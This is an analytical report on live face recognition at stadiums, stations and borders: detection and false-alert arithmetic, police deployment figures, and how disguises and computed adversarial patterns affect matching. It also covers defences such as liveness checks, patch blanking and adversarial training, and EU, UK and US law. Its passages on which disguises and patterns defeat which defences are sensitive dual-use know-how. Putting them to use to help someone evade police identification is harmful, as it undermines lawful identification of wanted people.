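A face-entry gate normally compares one face with one stored record. *Moving Goalposts*, a report on football by the campaign group Privacy International, describes Major League Baseball's "Go-Ahead Entry", in which fans send in a picture of their face and later walk in without showing a ticket. If such a gate failed for 1% of 60,000 fans, 600 people would have to show a ticket instead, so a failed match wouldn't look suspicious. But it wouldn't help a wanted man, just as it wouldn't at a passport gate. Where the scheme is voluntary, he can avoid the gate's camera by not signing up.

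Privacy International reports that the company running Madison Square Garden in New York used face recognition to check visitors against a watchlist and exclude people connected with legal action against it. In Europe, the football clubs Valencia, Osasuna and Metz tried face recognition to control entry or find banned supporters. The Spanish and French data protection authorities stepped in, partly because digital tickets would do the job with less intrusion.

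Bag and weapons searches look for objects and don't use face recognition, so changing one's face makes no difference to them, and passing a face scan doesn't mean that someone is unarmed. People mix these systems up easily. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* is about face recognition, but an earlier system that looked for fare dodgers had flagged the children in its headline when they walked closely behind their parents at stations.

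The 2026 World Cup provides little evidence, and most of it concerns entry gates. *Your Face Was the Ticket*, a blog article by rawveg, cites WIRED's confirmation in June that biometric readers were working at several American stadiums, and a Mexican announcement that entry there would be "100 per cent digitised" through biometric turnstiles. The article then treats the tournament's whole attendance, 6,810,966 people at 104 matches, as the number who went through face entry. That can't be right if only some stadiums had the readers or if fans could still use a ticket. Even an accurate count of the enrolled fans who got in would be little help in judging whether wanted people avoided the police.

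### Alerts in a crowd of 57,000

The expected numbers of correct and false alerts from a street scan depend on four values: the number of people who pass (n), the number of them on the watchlist (w), the share of those on the watchlist whom the software detects (d), and the chance that a person not on the watchlist sets off a false alert (f).

wanted people detected = w × d

wanted people missed = w × (1 − d)

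false alerts = (n − w) × f

In its 2026 test, NPL measured a detection rate of 89.3% at a threshold of 55, a setting that some police deployments use. It estimated one false alert per 57,000 people with a watchlist of 1,800 pictures, and one per 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. If 57,000 people walked past the cameras on their way to a stadium and 20 of them were on the watchlist, the software would detect about 18 of the 20 and miss about two. It would raise about one false alert with the shorter watchlist and ten with the longer one.

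With the long watchlist, about 64% of the alerts would be correct (17.9 out of 27.9). If only one wanted person had come to the match, the same software and watchlist would still raise ten false alerts, and only about 8% of the alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts therefore depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd as well as on the software.

Nobody has published a detection rate for disguised people in a real crowd, so these estimates use figures from other tests. In the US government's 2020 test of real medical masks, the median system's identification rate fell from 93% to 77%. The same proportional fall would reduce 89.3% to 74%. For a heavier disguise, the older network in the Noyes study missed about half of the people who had changed several things at once, which would reduce 89.3% to about 45%.

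| Situation | Detection rate | Detected, out of 20 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPL's rate, no disguise | 89% | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| All 20 wear medical masks | 74% | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| All 20 are heavily disguised | 45% | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| Cambridge's rate, no disguise | 51% | 10.1 | 9.9 |

The number of false alerts stays about the same, because the 20 disguises don't change anyone else's face. Both disguise rows probably overstate the effect on current software, because the tests behind them used older networks.

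The last row comes from a field test of Corsight's software that the University of Cambridge ran for Essex Police. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes 188 actors walking past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. At the same threshold of 55, the software detected only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

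The gap between 89% and 51% is nearly as large as the assumed effect of a heavy disguise, and people in Chelmsford were missed without wearing one. NPL's conditions made recognition easier because it photographed the volunteers on the day they walked past and told them not to look down at their phones. Custody pictures are often years old, and many people in the street are looking at their phones. The software may also have changed between the two tests. In *Live Facial Recognition*, a 2026 explanation of the results, Essex Police note that both studies found an effect of the surroundings, but they don't explain the gap.

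Police could respond to disguises by lowering the threshold, but the extra false alerts outweigh the gain in detection. At a threshold of 45, the detection rate NPL measured rises to 93.8%, and the false alert rate with 18,000 pictures rises to one in 830. In the stadium example, the police would find about one more wanted person and get 69 false alerts instead of ten. Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to British police, considered a much smaller change for Essex, from 55 to 51, and thought a 1.7-point gain in detection wasn't necessarily worth the extra false alerts.

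A false alert can lead police to hold an innocent person in the street. City AM reports that in 2024 cameras on a police van wrongly picked out a London man, Shaun Thompson, and that officers held him for about 30 minutes.

### From Cardiff to Manchester

Early results were poor. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system made over 2,000 false matches, according to Privacy International. The force's own figures showed that 173 of 2,470 alerts were correct. In London, University of Essex researchers watched six Metropolitan Police trials and judged that only eight of 42 matches were correct, according to Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The Met, which had commissioned the study, attacked its findings.

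Such disputes are partly about which number to divide by. If 34,000 people pass a camera and 34 set off a false alert while eight wanted people set off a correct one, then 81% of the alerts are wrong, which matters to an officer about to stop someone. A passer-by who wants to know the chance of being stopped needs a different figure, the 99.9% of people not on the list who passed without a false alert.

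Germany's Federal Police tested three facial recognition systems on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The interior ministry reported that the systems recognised over 80% of the volunteers on average and raised fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the ministry got its result by combining the three systems. Even at the reported rate, a station with 100,000 daily passengers could have had up to 100 false alerts a day.

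Police forces now report far fewer false alerts. Mansfield compares NEC's 2022 software with earlier versions, which recognised 72% of the people sought and raised a false alert for one person in 1,000, using a watchlist of 2,000 to 4,000 pictures. The 2022 software raised a false alert for one person in 6,000, using a watchlist of 10,000 pictures.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Reported result |
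|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 231 uses in 2025 | About 4 million | 801 arrests |
| Croydon, fixed cameras for six months | Almost 500,000 | One false alert |
| Western Australia | Over 900,000 | 209 alerts, and 79 arrests in the first three months |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 57 arrests, no false matches |
| Manchester city centre, five days | About 114,500 | 55 alerts, none recorded as false, and 14 arrests |
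| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | About 530,000 | One alert, which was false |

The Metropolitan Police figures are those its lawyers gave the High Court. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests for the same year, perhaps because the two counts include different arrests. The Croydon result comes from a police press release quoted in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, and the Essex result comes from a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The Manchester totals are the sums of five city-centre entries from December 2025 and January 2026 in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

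The false alert counts are lower than NPL's rates predict. At those rates, Essex would have had about six false matches from 353,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800, and about 62 with a watchlist of 18,000. One reason may be that NPL's estimate depends on very few people. At the threshold of 55, three volunteers caused all seven false alerts. Officers may also fail to record some false alerts, or wrongly mark them as correct when they don't manage to speak to the person. We can't tell from arrest counts how many wanted people the cameras missed.

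### Scans at football matches

Police in England now use live face recognition at some football matches, and the Premier League pays for part of this. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that the league gave the Metropolitan Police £3.42 million to try it at matches in London. The force had used it at six Premier League matches, starting with Arsenal against Tottenham in September 2023, and planned to use it again when Chelsea played Tottenham, with two vans parked near Earl's Court and West Brompton stations. The watchlist would include people banned from football matches over incidents connected with either club, people wanted for serious crimes or on a court warrant, and missing people.

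Merseyside Police started using live facial recognition in December 2025 and used it at Everton's match against Manchester United in February 2026. Matthew Feeney of the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that no law governs who can be on a watchlist or which occasions justify a scan (Big Brother Watch, *Police to scan football fans’ faces in Liverpool using live facial recognition*, 2026).

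These announcements describe plans, not results, so they can't show how many banned fans got past the cameras. A banned fan has an unusual advantage, because he can cover his chin with a scarf and his forehead with a hat without standing out. But the police can use an unusually short watchlist chosen for each match, which keeps false alerts rare and lets them use a lower threshold.

### Half a million faces and no match

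The results of the rail trial most resemble mass evasion. British Transport Police scanned passengers at some of London's busiest stations 18 times between February and July 2026, and the only alert was false. TechRadar's *London Underground is trialing live face scanning from today*, which covered the start of a second trial in August, reported a total of 530,000 faces scanned, with no matches and no arrests. The first trial cost £320,786, according to Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on The Guardian.

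Manchester's city-centre cameras raised about one alert for every 2,080 faces. At that rate, 530,000 faces would have produced about 255 alerts. But several things could explain the difference even if nobody wore a disguise.

The two forces used different watchlists. On those five days Greater Manchester Police used lists of about 8,700 to 9,400 pictures. British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* limits the rail pilot to serious and high-harm offences, and the force's policy document describes a search for people wanted by the force or the courts and people subject to police or court conditions. The stations had only one false alert, which also suggests a short list or a strict threshold. With NEC's 2022 software at its default setting, 530,000 faces would produce about 88 false alerts against 10,000 pictures and about nine against 1,000.

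Chance also affects the number of alerts, especially in small scans. Greater Manchester Police got 15 alerts from 40,766 faces in the city centre on 12 December 2025, and none from 1,824 faces at a shopping precinct in Pendleton the next day. Even at the city-centre rate, a scan that small would raise no alerts about half the time. At Manchester Airport the software raised two alerts one day and none the next. A UK government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), lists three days at the port of Holyhead, covering ten sailings and 2,038 faces, with no alerts. Later that month an 11-minute session there scanned 450 faces and found one person on the list.

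Chance alone is a poor explanation for the result from 530,000 faces, however. If five people on the rail watchlist had walked past with their faces showing, software with NPL's 89% detection rate would have missed all five about once in 62,000 trials. At Cambridge's 51%, that would have happened about 3% of the time. So probably very few people on the list walked through the scanned area looking roughly like their photographs.

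That leaves three possibilities, and the totals don't show which occurred. Perhaps hardly anyone on the list used those stations at those hours, perhaps some saw the cameras and went another way, or perhaps some walked through with their faces hidden. Going another way takes little effort and no disguise, because the force announces each deployment, puts up signs and offers other routes to people who don't want to be scanned. TechRadar remarks that criminals can presumably use those routes too.

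Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, gave a similar explanation. He said the place, the time of day, the watchlist and the chance that certain people are present all have to be right. Sampson, who is also a director of Facewatch, which provides face recognition to shops, said a shop succeeds when thieves stay away, whereas the police succeed when they make an arrest. Even if the cameras did keep wanted people out of the stations, the police could not show it from these figures.

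### Does a changed appearance work in a crowd?

Whether a changed appearance defeats the checks at a crowded venue depends on the type of check. It makes no difference to a bag search, and at a ticket gate it only gets the person sent to a member of staff. In a street scan, whether it works depends on the size of the change and the quality of the camera's picture.

Ordinary accessories don't seem to be enough to evade recognition. NPL filmed on bright, sunny days, when several volunteers and many of the people around them wore sunhats and sunglasses. Both products still recognised volunteers on 89% of walks overall. NPL didn't publish a separate figure for the volunteers in hats, so hats could have considerably reduced recognition of those volunteers while hardly changing the average. NPL also left out people who avoid showing their faces to the camera, deliberately or not, because it was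 testing the software on the faces that it does process.

Crowds help someone who has changed only a little. The cameras in Chelmsford missed about half the undisguised actors, so a person there needs only a small further drop in the match score to go unrecognised. But he can't tell beforehand whether a camera is as good as the one in Piccadilly Circus, where Corsight's software recognised people on 93% of walks, or more like Chelmsford's.

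Someone who evades the live cameras can still be identified in a later search. Mansfield also searched for the volunteers using about 4,000 still photographs taken around the time of the walks, and the software ranked the right person first every time, out of more than 178,000 pictures. This included 13 searches in which shadows or glasses had pushed the score below the highest score for any two different people. These were good pictures of cooperative people, so a blurred frame from a crowd would do worse. In the rail trial, British Transport Police immediately delete the scanned faces of people who aren't on the watchlist, but they keep the normal security footage for 31 days, so investigators can search it after an offence.

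### Disguises that failed and disguises that worked

The best-known example of a costume failing to prevent recognition comes from the 2019 carnival in Salvador, Brazil. According to press reports, police arrested a young man wanted for murder after their face recognition cameras picked him out, although he was dressed as a woman. The case isn't a strong test of disguise, because men often dress as women at that carnival and he may not have been trying to hide. The software also compares only faces, so if his was bare, it had nearly as much to work with as usual.

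A disguise can also fail because people notice it. In January 2019 the BBC filmed a man who covered the lower part of his face as he walked past a Metropolitan Police facial recognition trial in Romford, east London. The software may well have been unable to read his face, but officers stopped him because he had hidden it. They took his picture and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Covering one's face might attract less attention at a winter football match than on a shopping street.

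Good evidence of success is rarer. The passenger who boarded an international flight in an old man's mask got past people comparing faces by eye, but nobody has shown that he also beat a face recognition camera. The airline's staff found out only because he took the mask off during the flight. If he had kept it on, nobody would know that it had worked.

### The evaders nobody counts

Police usually learn about a disguise only when it fails and they arrest the wearer. When a disguise works, the software deletes the face and the log adds one to the total number of faces seen. Suppose that 100 wanted people pass the cameras in disguise in a year and the software identifies 60 of them. The police can announce up to 60 arrests, and the other 40 people are unlikely to come forward. Anyone collecting cases from the news would conclude that disguise never works, although in this example it worked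 40% of the time.

It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a disguise worked. Someone who films himself wearing patterned glasses as he walks past a police van, and isn't stopped, may believe the glasses worked. But if he isn't on the watchlist, he almost certainly wouldn't have been stopped anyway.

Totals don't help much either, because few wanted people will be disguised on any given day. In the stadium example, if four of the 20 wore medical masks, the expected number of detections would fall from 17.9 to 17.2. The number of alerts in the Manchester log ranges from seven to 15 per city-centre day, so nobody could spot a difference that small.

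Police could measure the effect directly by repeating the Chelmsford test with some of the actors in disguise. Each actor would walk past the same cameras several times, with and without the wig, mask or hat, so that the comparison doesn't depend on who is easy to recognise. When officers arrest someone on the watchlist by other means, they could also check the last 31 days of station footage to see whether he had walked past a live camera and what he was wearing. They would find some successful evaders this way, but only those who were later caught.

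## Defences, testing and law

A defence against disguise can detect that something is wrong with a face, or it can recognise the person anyway. Detection is often enough at a passport gate, because the gate stays shut and an officer comes over. It helps much less with a street camera, where the software may flag a passer-by's odd glasses without establishing whether he is on the watchlist, and officers can't stop everyone who wears odd glasses. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about digitally edited pictures. Even a perfect detector of edits would not identify the person, and a system that rejected every edited picture would turn away many people who had only used a beauty filter.

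### Checking that the face is real

Software that detects presentation attacks looks for signs that the camera is seeing paper, a screen or a mask. A depth camera measures the distance to many points on the face, so a printed photograph appears flat. Near-infrared light reflects differently from skin than from paper or silicone. A living face also blinks, and the nose shifts relative to the cheeks when the head turns, so some gates and phone apps ask people to blink or turn their heads.

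These checks work better at a gate than on a street. The depth camera that Ibsen and colleagues used has a range of at most ten metres, and ordinary street cameras have no depth sensor. A blink is hard to see in a face 40 pixels wide, and police cannot ask each person in a crowd to turn their head.

The checks also do badly against tricks their designers didn't foresee. When Ibsen and colleagues tested five detection methods on T-shirts with printed faces in 2022, the best one, which combined several kinds of evidence, had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. At that setting, it accepts one attack in eight and wrongly flags one honest person in eight. Staff at a gate might be able to check the flagged travellers, but a street camera that 10,000 people pass would wrongly flag about 1,250 of them. Pushing a hand or an object under the shirt can also fool a depth check by giving the printed face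 a three-dimensional shape.

A strict threshold is a simpler protection against impersonation. Ibsen and colleagues describe a test of custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems. The systems accepted the masks in at most 28.2% of attempts when the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons, and rejected them when it allowed one in 10,000. But as with the forehead stickers, a stricter threshold helps someone trying to avoid a match.

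### Comparing the face with the body

Most detectors examine only the cropped face, and a good print on a T-shirt looks convincing without the shirt around it. The method that Ibsen and colleagues added in 2026 uses the whole picture. One program draws a box around the person and another draws a box around each face. The software then measures the gap between the top of the lowest face and the top of the highest body. A real face starts near the top of the body and a printed one starts well below it, so the software treats a large gap as an attack.

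The method separated every T-shirt picture from 152 ordinary pictures of 19 people. But the researchers chose the best threshold using these same pictures, all taken in one room, so the method might make errors on other people and clothes.

The check needs only an ordinary colour camera, but it assumes that one person is in view, as at a border gate that admits travellers one at a time. On a pavement, it would mistake a child in front of a tall adult for an attack. Software could pair each face with its own body, though bodies overlap in a crowd. Ibsen and colleagues add that the check would miss someone who held the printed face in front of their own.

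### Checking a face piece by piece

A detector that looks for computed patterns is usually a neural network too, so an attacker with a copy can design a pattern that fools both the detector and the face matcher, as Sharif and colleagues did with their 2018 glasses. *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) describes a defence designed to make this harder. The software cuts each face into nine pieces at random positions, and a network judges each piece separately. It rejects the picture if any piece looks suspicious, so the attacker has to fool the network on all nine pieces without knowing where the cuts will fall.

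The test used digital pictures of 526 people with simulated hat stickers and glasses. The table gives the share of attacks that got past the detector, with ranges covering different networks.

| What the attacker had | Whole-face detector, hat | Whole-face detector, glasses | Random pieces, hat | Random pieces, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face matcher only | 0–0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the detection method | 9–47% | 3–19% | 0–4% | 0–0.6% |
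| Also the detector itself | 100% | 99% | 59% | 37% |

The middle row is the most realistic case for a determined attacker, who might guess the method but not steal the network. When Xie and colleagues adjusted the attack to focus more on fooling the detector, the share of glasses that got past one version of the detector rose from 0.6% to 9%.

Repeating the check on several video frames, with new cuts each time, could help even after a theft. If the frames were independent, a hat that passes 59% of the time would pass ten in a row about once in 200 attempts (0.59¹⁰). But the hat stays the same, so an attack that passes once is more likely to pass again. Repetition also rejects more honest people. One version of the detector rejected 1.3% of their pictures, and over ten independent frames it would reject about 12% of honest people at least once.

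### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while the network is learning and teach it the correct answer for each one. The finished network needs no extra equipment or processing time, so the method works with ordinary street cameras. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training and protects against specific attacks while leaving the network open to others.

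Results for defences against worn items vary widely. DOA, a training method by Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, pastes a computed rectangle onto each training picture where it most disrupts recognition. Xie and colleagues report that, in a test with ten people, a network trained this way was right about 85% of the time when people wore glasses computed to fool it. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports 3% in a test with 100 people. DOA also lowered accuracy on untouched pictures to 80%, from 89% for an undefended network. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the gap is too wide to rely on the 85% figure.

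Shapira and colleagues trained networks against subtler changes, such as slight ageing or a turned head, which an image generator adds to a photograph. The generator represents each face as a list of numbers. The attack nudges that list in whichever direction lowers the match score, and a cap on the total change keeps the person recognisable to a human. Strong versions of the attack are too slow to run on every training picture, so they used a weak, fast one. For each edited picture, the network then tries to reduce this quantity:

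max(0, similarity(edited, stranger) − similarity(edited, same person) + μ)

The stranger is the most similar other person in the current batch of pictures, and μ is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.20, if the edited picture scores 0.45 against the stranger and 0.50 against the right person, the result is 0.15, and training adjusts the network. If the scores are 0.20 and 0.60, the result is 0 and the network stays as it is.

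This defence raised recognition of attacked pictures by up to 28.6% over undefended networks, while defences designed for other attacks raised it by at most 6%. Against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training, the gain reached 46.3%. These are the best results across several settings, on test sets of 216 and 156 pairs of photographs. Shapira and colleagues tested only digital attacks, not accessories worn in front of a camera.

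They also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack as well. It helped against DiffPrivate but made recognition worse under their own attack.

### Covering the pattern before matching

Liu and colleagues' defence finds a suspicious patch, blanks it out and matches what remains. They built it in stages:

1. They trained the face matcher on pictures with irregular holes, so that it could cope with missing parts.
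2. They computed attack patches in many random shapes.
3. They trained a second network to mark which pixels belong to a patch.
4. They divided each picture into 64 squares and blanked every square in which that network had marked more than a few pixels.

The last step guards against an attacker who has a copy of the marking network. In a 112-pixel picture, each square holds 196 pixels, and marking 15 of them is enough to blank the whole square. The attacker therefore has to hide nearly the whole patch from the network.

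The table shows how often the software still identified the right person out of 100.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses, defence unknown to attacker | Glasses, defence known | Patterned mask, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (DOA) | 80% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Blanking only the marked pixels | 94% | 91% | 16% | 5% |
| Blanking whole squares | 94% | 85% | 83% | 82% |

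Testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it is of little value. The defence in the third row fell from 91% to 16% once the attacker knew about it.

Results were more mixed for networks that compare embeddings, as police software does. With one false match allowed per 1,000 comparisons, five such networks recognised between 73% and 98% of people wearing the glasses, compared with at least 98% without them. The 100-person system is the only one for which Liu and colleagues report attacks by someone who knows the defence. They also added the patterns digitally, so they didn't test printed glasses or poor light.

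The method needs only an ordinary camera. If it works, the matcher receives a face image with the area covered by the glasses missing, so adversarial glasses protect their wearer about as well as plain dark ones, by covering the eyes.

### Methods with a mathematical guarantee

Unlike the methods above, *PatchCleanser* (2021) comes with a proof. The software slides a blank square across the picture and identifies the picture at each position. The positions are chosen so that at least one square hides the attacker's whole patch, wherever it is. If every answer agrees, the software accepts it. If some answers disagree, the software leaves the square at each position that gave a minority answer and slides a second square across the picture. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same at every position of the second square.

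The defence rejects a wrong dissenting answer because one of the second squares will hide the patch and restore the right name. It accepts the right answer because the first square already hides the patch. The proof holds if the patch fits under one square and the network identifies the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of squares.

Both conditions are hard to meet for faces. Two squares large enough to cover a pair of glasses can also hide most of what identifies a person. In Liu and colleagues' test, PatchCleanser identified only 5% of people wearing glasses with computed patterns. Its proof was correct but didn't cover patches of that size and shape.

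Checking the guarantee also requires a clean picture and the right name, which an operator doesn't have for a passer-by. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first method of this masking type to certify pictures that already contain a patch once the system is in service. Another kind of guarantee holds only while changes to the pixels stay within a set limit. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes a face recognition model by Paik and colleagues with a proven guarantee of this kind, but it applies only to small changes, and glasses or paint replace the pixels they cover. Wang and colleagues say that researchers have made little use of certified defences in face recognition, perhaps because the models are so complex. No published guarantee yet covers a watchlist camera facing someone in computed glasses.

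### What extra video frames can do

Extra frames help against some disguises more than others, and the reason is easy to write down. Treat the embedding from frame number i as the sum of the person's usual embedding p, a fixed shift d that the disguise causes, and a random error nᵢ from blur, light and movement. The average over k frames is:

p + d + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k

If the errors are independent, averaging 16 frames cuts the random part of the error to a quarter but leaves the shift d unchanged. Averaging therefore works well against a dim picture but has no effect on a pattern that works equally well in every frame.

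Physical adversarial patterns work better from some angles than others, so a system can counter them by raising an alert on the best single frame. But every frame is another chance to match a stranger by mistake. If one frame in 10,000 produced a false match, a passer-by filmed in 20 independent frames would set off a false alert up to once in 500 walks. Requiring several matching frames reduces false alerts but makes evasion easier, and it let computed makeup defeat the corridor system that Guetta and colleagues tested.

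### When the face is hidden

Software can also search for a person by body shape and clothing, which helps to follow someone in a mask from camera to camera, perhaps back to a place where their face was uncovered. Claudel and colleagues tested two networks on Market-1501, which has 32,668 pictures of 1,501 pedestrians from six cameras. With no adversarial patch, the networks put the right person first in 100% and 97% of searches.

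The conspicuous patch defeated both networks, but the unfamiliar network still ranked the right person first 87% of the time against the natural-looking patch. People in Market-1501 wear the same clothes from one camera to the next, so this accuracy doesn't show much about how well the network would find someone the following week, when a different coat may work as well as a computed pattern.

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from a sequence of silhouettes. On a standard laboratory collection, GaitSet, a 2018 method by Chao and colleagues, correctly identified 95% of walkers under normal conditions, 87% when they carried a bag and 70% when they wore a coat. The collection has only 124 people, so identifying people across a city would be much harder. Kilany and Mahfouz rank gait among the less reliable ways to identify someone, and the iris, the coloured ring of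 the eye, among the more reliable.

Iris matching is very accurate on good pictures. In a 2018 NIST test, the best algorithm missed fewer than 1% of genuine pairs when set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons. Iris matching normally needs a near-infrared camera and a person looking into it from close by. It can therefore help at a border gate when someone wears a mask, but it doesn't work with ordinary street cameras. Patterned contact lenses or closed eyes can hide the iris.

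### What official tests leave out

In 2023, NIST published a test of 82 presentation-attack detectors from 45 developers. The detectors had to spot nine kinds of attack in ordinary colour images, and none caught all nine. NIST counted the attacks each detector missed and the genuine people it wrongly flagged. The test covered people hiding their identity as well as people claiming someone else's.

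Tests of police products measure other things, such as whether accuracy differs by sex, age or ethnicity. None of the police trials described in the previous section put people in computer-designed glasses, stickers or makeup. A supplier or a force may have tried this privately, but buyers can't check unpublished results.

Designing such a test is also harder than measuring ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers use different distances, angles and lighting, and have no shared framework for comparing attacks. The tester would need the supplier's help, because a useful test would give the attacker a copy of the software and full knowledge of its defences. Someone who tries only a few patterns designed for other networks may find that none works and wrongly conclude that the product is safe. The test would also include a blank patch of the same size as a control.

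### Rules for police in the EU, the UK and the US

Comiter wanted compulsory security rules for companies that sell AI to governments, and the European Union has come closest to that. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies face identification at a distance as a "high-risk" use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their results, including through adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risk, but the article sets no required level of resistance, so its effect will depend on technical standards and on how strictly regulators interpret it.

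This duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed it from August 2026 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), it will apply to face identification from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. One-to-one checks that only confirm a claimed identity, as at a passport gate, fall outside the high-risk category for biometric identification.

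The Act's limits on live facial recognition have applied since 2 February 2025. Police may not use it in public places except to:

- find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. A watchlist of football fans with banning orders, like the one planned in London, would not fit any of the exceptions. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its own.

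Police in England and Wales have used live facial recognition without a specific act of Parliament, relying on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and national guidance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. The force's policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. That ruling helps explain why official British tests concentrate on fairness. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

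The United States has no federal law on police facial recognition, so the rules depend on the state or city. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2019. A Washington State law requires companies that supply government agencies to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for differences in performance between groups. It doesn't require anyone to test for evasion.

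### Laws against covering the face

Police would have less need for most of these defences if everyone had to show their face. In Britain, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police in a designated area order people to remove items worn mainly to hide their identity. People who refuse can be jailed for a month or fined £1,000. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out a broader offence of wearing something that hides the wearer's identity in a protest area that police have designated, even if no officer has asked them to take it off. The bill allows a defence for people who do so for health, religious or work reasons.

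Many American laws against masks date from efforts to stop the Ku Klux Klan from terrorising people anonymously. Georgia passed one in 1951. Its Supreme Court upheld the law in 1990, but limited it to cases where the wearer should know that wearing the mask will make others fear violence. New York repealed its much older law in 2020, when the state wanted people to wear masks against COVID-19. In 2024 Nassau County, on Long Island, made it a crime to hide one's identity with a mask in public, with exceptions for health and religion. The same year, North Carolina increased the punishment for crimes committed while masked.

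Supporters argue that masks make violence easier, because people who expect no consequences are bolder and witnesses can't identify them. A crowd can also be more frightening when it is masked. An order to unmask lets police act before anyone gets hurt, whereas a heavier sentence works only if they catch the person. The exceptions are meant to protect people who cover their faces for other reasons.

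Opponents of mask bans reply that most masked protesters commit no other crime and may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a hostile employer, an abusive former partner or a foreign government that punishes relatives at home. Facial recognition strengthens this argument because police can now search a face from a crowd against millions of photographs years later, whereas previously it was mainly people who already knew a protester who could recognise them. Hungary changed its law in March 2025 so that police could use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Pride marches. Health exceptions also leave officers to judge a stranger's medical reasons on the spot. Disability Rights New York sued Nassau County over this, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

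The strongest of these objections apply to laws that punish concealment itself. A provision like North Carolina's, which increases the punishment for crimes committed while masked, leaves peaceful protesters alone but doesn't give police the power to unmask a crowd they expect to turn violent. The value of that power depends on how often police can tell such a crowd from a peaceful one. There are anecdotes on both sides from the history of mask laws, but no good measurement.

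These laws also fit computed disguises badly. A balaclava hides a person from everyone, but a court would have to decide whether wearing patterned glasses or face paint that misleads only software counts as hiding one's identity.
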